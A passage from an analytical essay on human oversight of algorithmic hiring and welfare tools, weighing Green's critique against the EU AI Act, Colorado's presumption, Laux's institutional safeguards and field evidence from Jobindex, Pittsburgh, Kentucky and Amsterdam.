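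A public employer with the CV tool would have to ask whether past shortlists were a suitable basis for ranking applicants. It would also have to test whether recruiters using the tool found the qualified women it had ranked too low. If the recruiters read only the top 50 CVs, the test would show that they missed those ranked below that.

Neither law requires such a trial. Colorado's presumption is open to Green's criticism because the evidence that rebuts it concerns the reviewer's time, authority and independence, and an employer doesn't have to show that its reviewers catch errors. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but the main duty is to give them the means to intervene, which they may still use badly.

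### Can Article 14 work as one layer among several?

*Better together?*, a Cambridge University Press article, defends Article 14 as one part of a wider system of governance. Article 10 of the Act makes the developer responsible for repairing a model's training data, so on this view it is a mistake to ask whether a recruiter can do it. The recruiter handles the cases that remain, such as a CV in an unusual format or a candidate whose circumstances the model could not take into account.

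This is a good reply to the objection that oversight rules leave the underlying system alone, because the AI Act, unlike many of the policies Green criticises, requires work on the data. But reviewers depend on the developer's instructions to learn about a system's limits, so a developer that misses a bias will also fail to warn them about it, and both may then miss the same women. The argument is also weaker until December 2027, when the high-risk duties take effect.

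In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts more of Green's diagnosis. Laux assumes that reviewers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and asks how institutions could guard against this. Borrowing from democratic government, Laux proposes that overseers should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide in groups where possible and answer to courts. Someone should also check the overseers. An employer could do this by having a second team re-examine a random sample of rejections and compare the recruiters' errors for women and men.

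The field evidence suggests that Green's first claim is too strong if it means that reviewers can never oversee a tool effectively. Recruiters at Jobindex and child welfare workers in Pittsburgh narrowed the gaps their tools would have produced alone, but judges in Kentucky widened one. An agency could hardly have predicted which result it would get, which supports Green's demand for evidence about the particular reviewers and system.

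Green designed the second stage for governments, so it is less clear how it would work for private companies. Companies that buy hiring software have no electorate to approve it. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but telling them is much weaker than asking their permission, and job applicants usually have no representatives.

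A majority of the public might also approve a system whose mistakes fall mostly on a minority. Amsterdam came fairly close to Green's first stage, with published plans, bias tests and a comparison with its caseworkers, but the tests gave it misplaced confidence. Its Participation Council of benefit recipients objected, and giving the council a veto would have stopped the project before the pilot.

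Stopping it then would have left decisions to caseworkers, who had their own bias. Green's procedure places the burden of proof on the new algorithm, so an old, unfair process could survive because nobody has to justify it. A city could avoid this by requiring the same evidence about the existing process before choosing between them.
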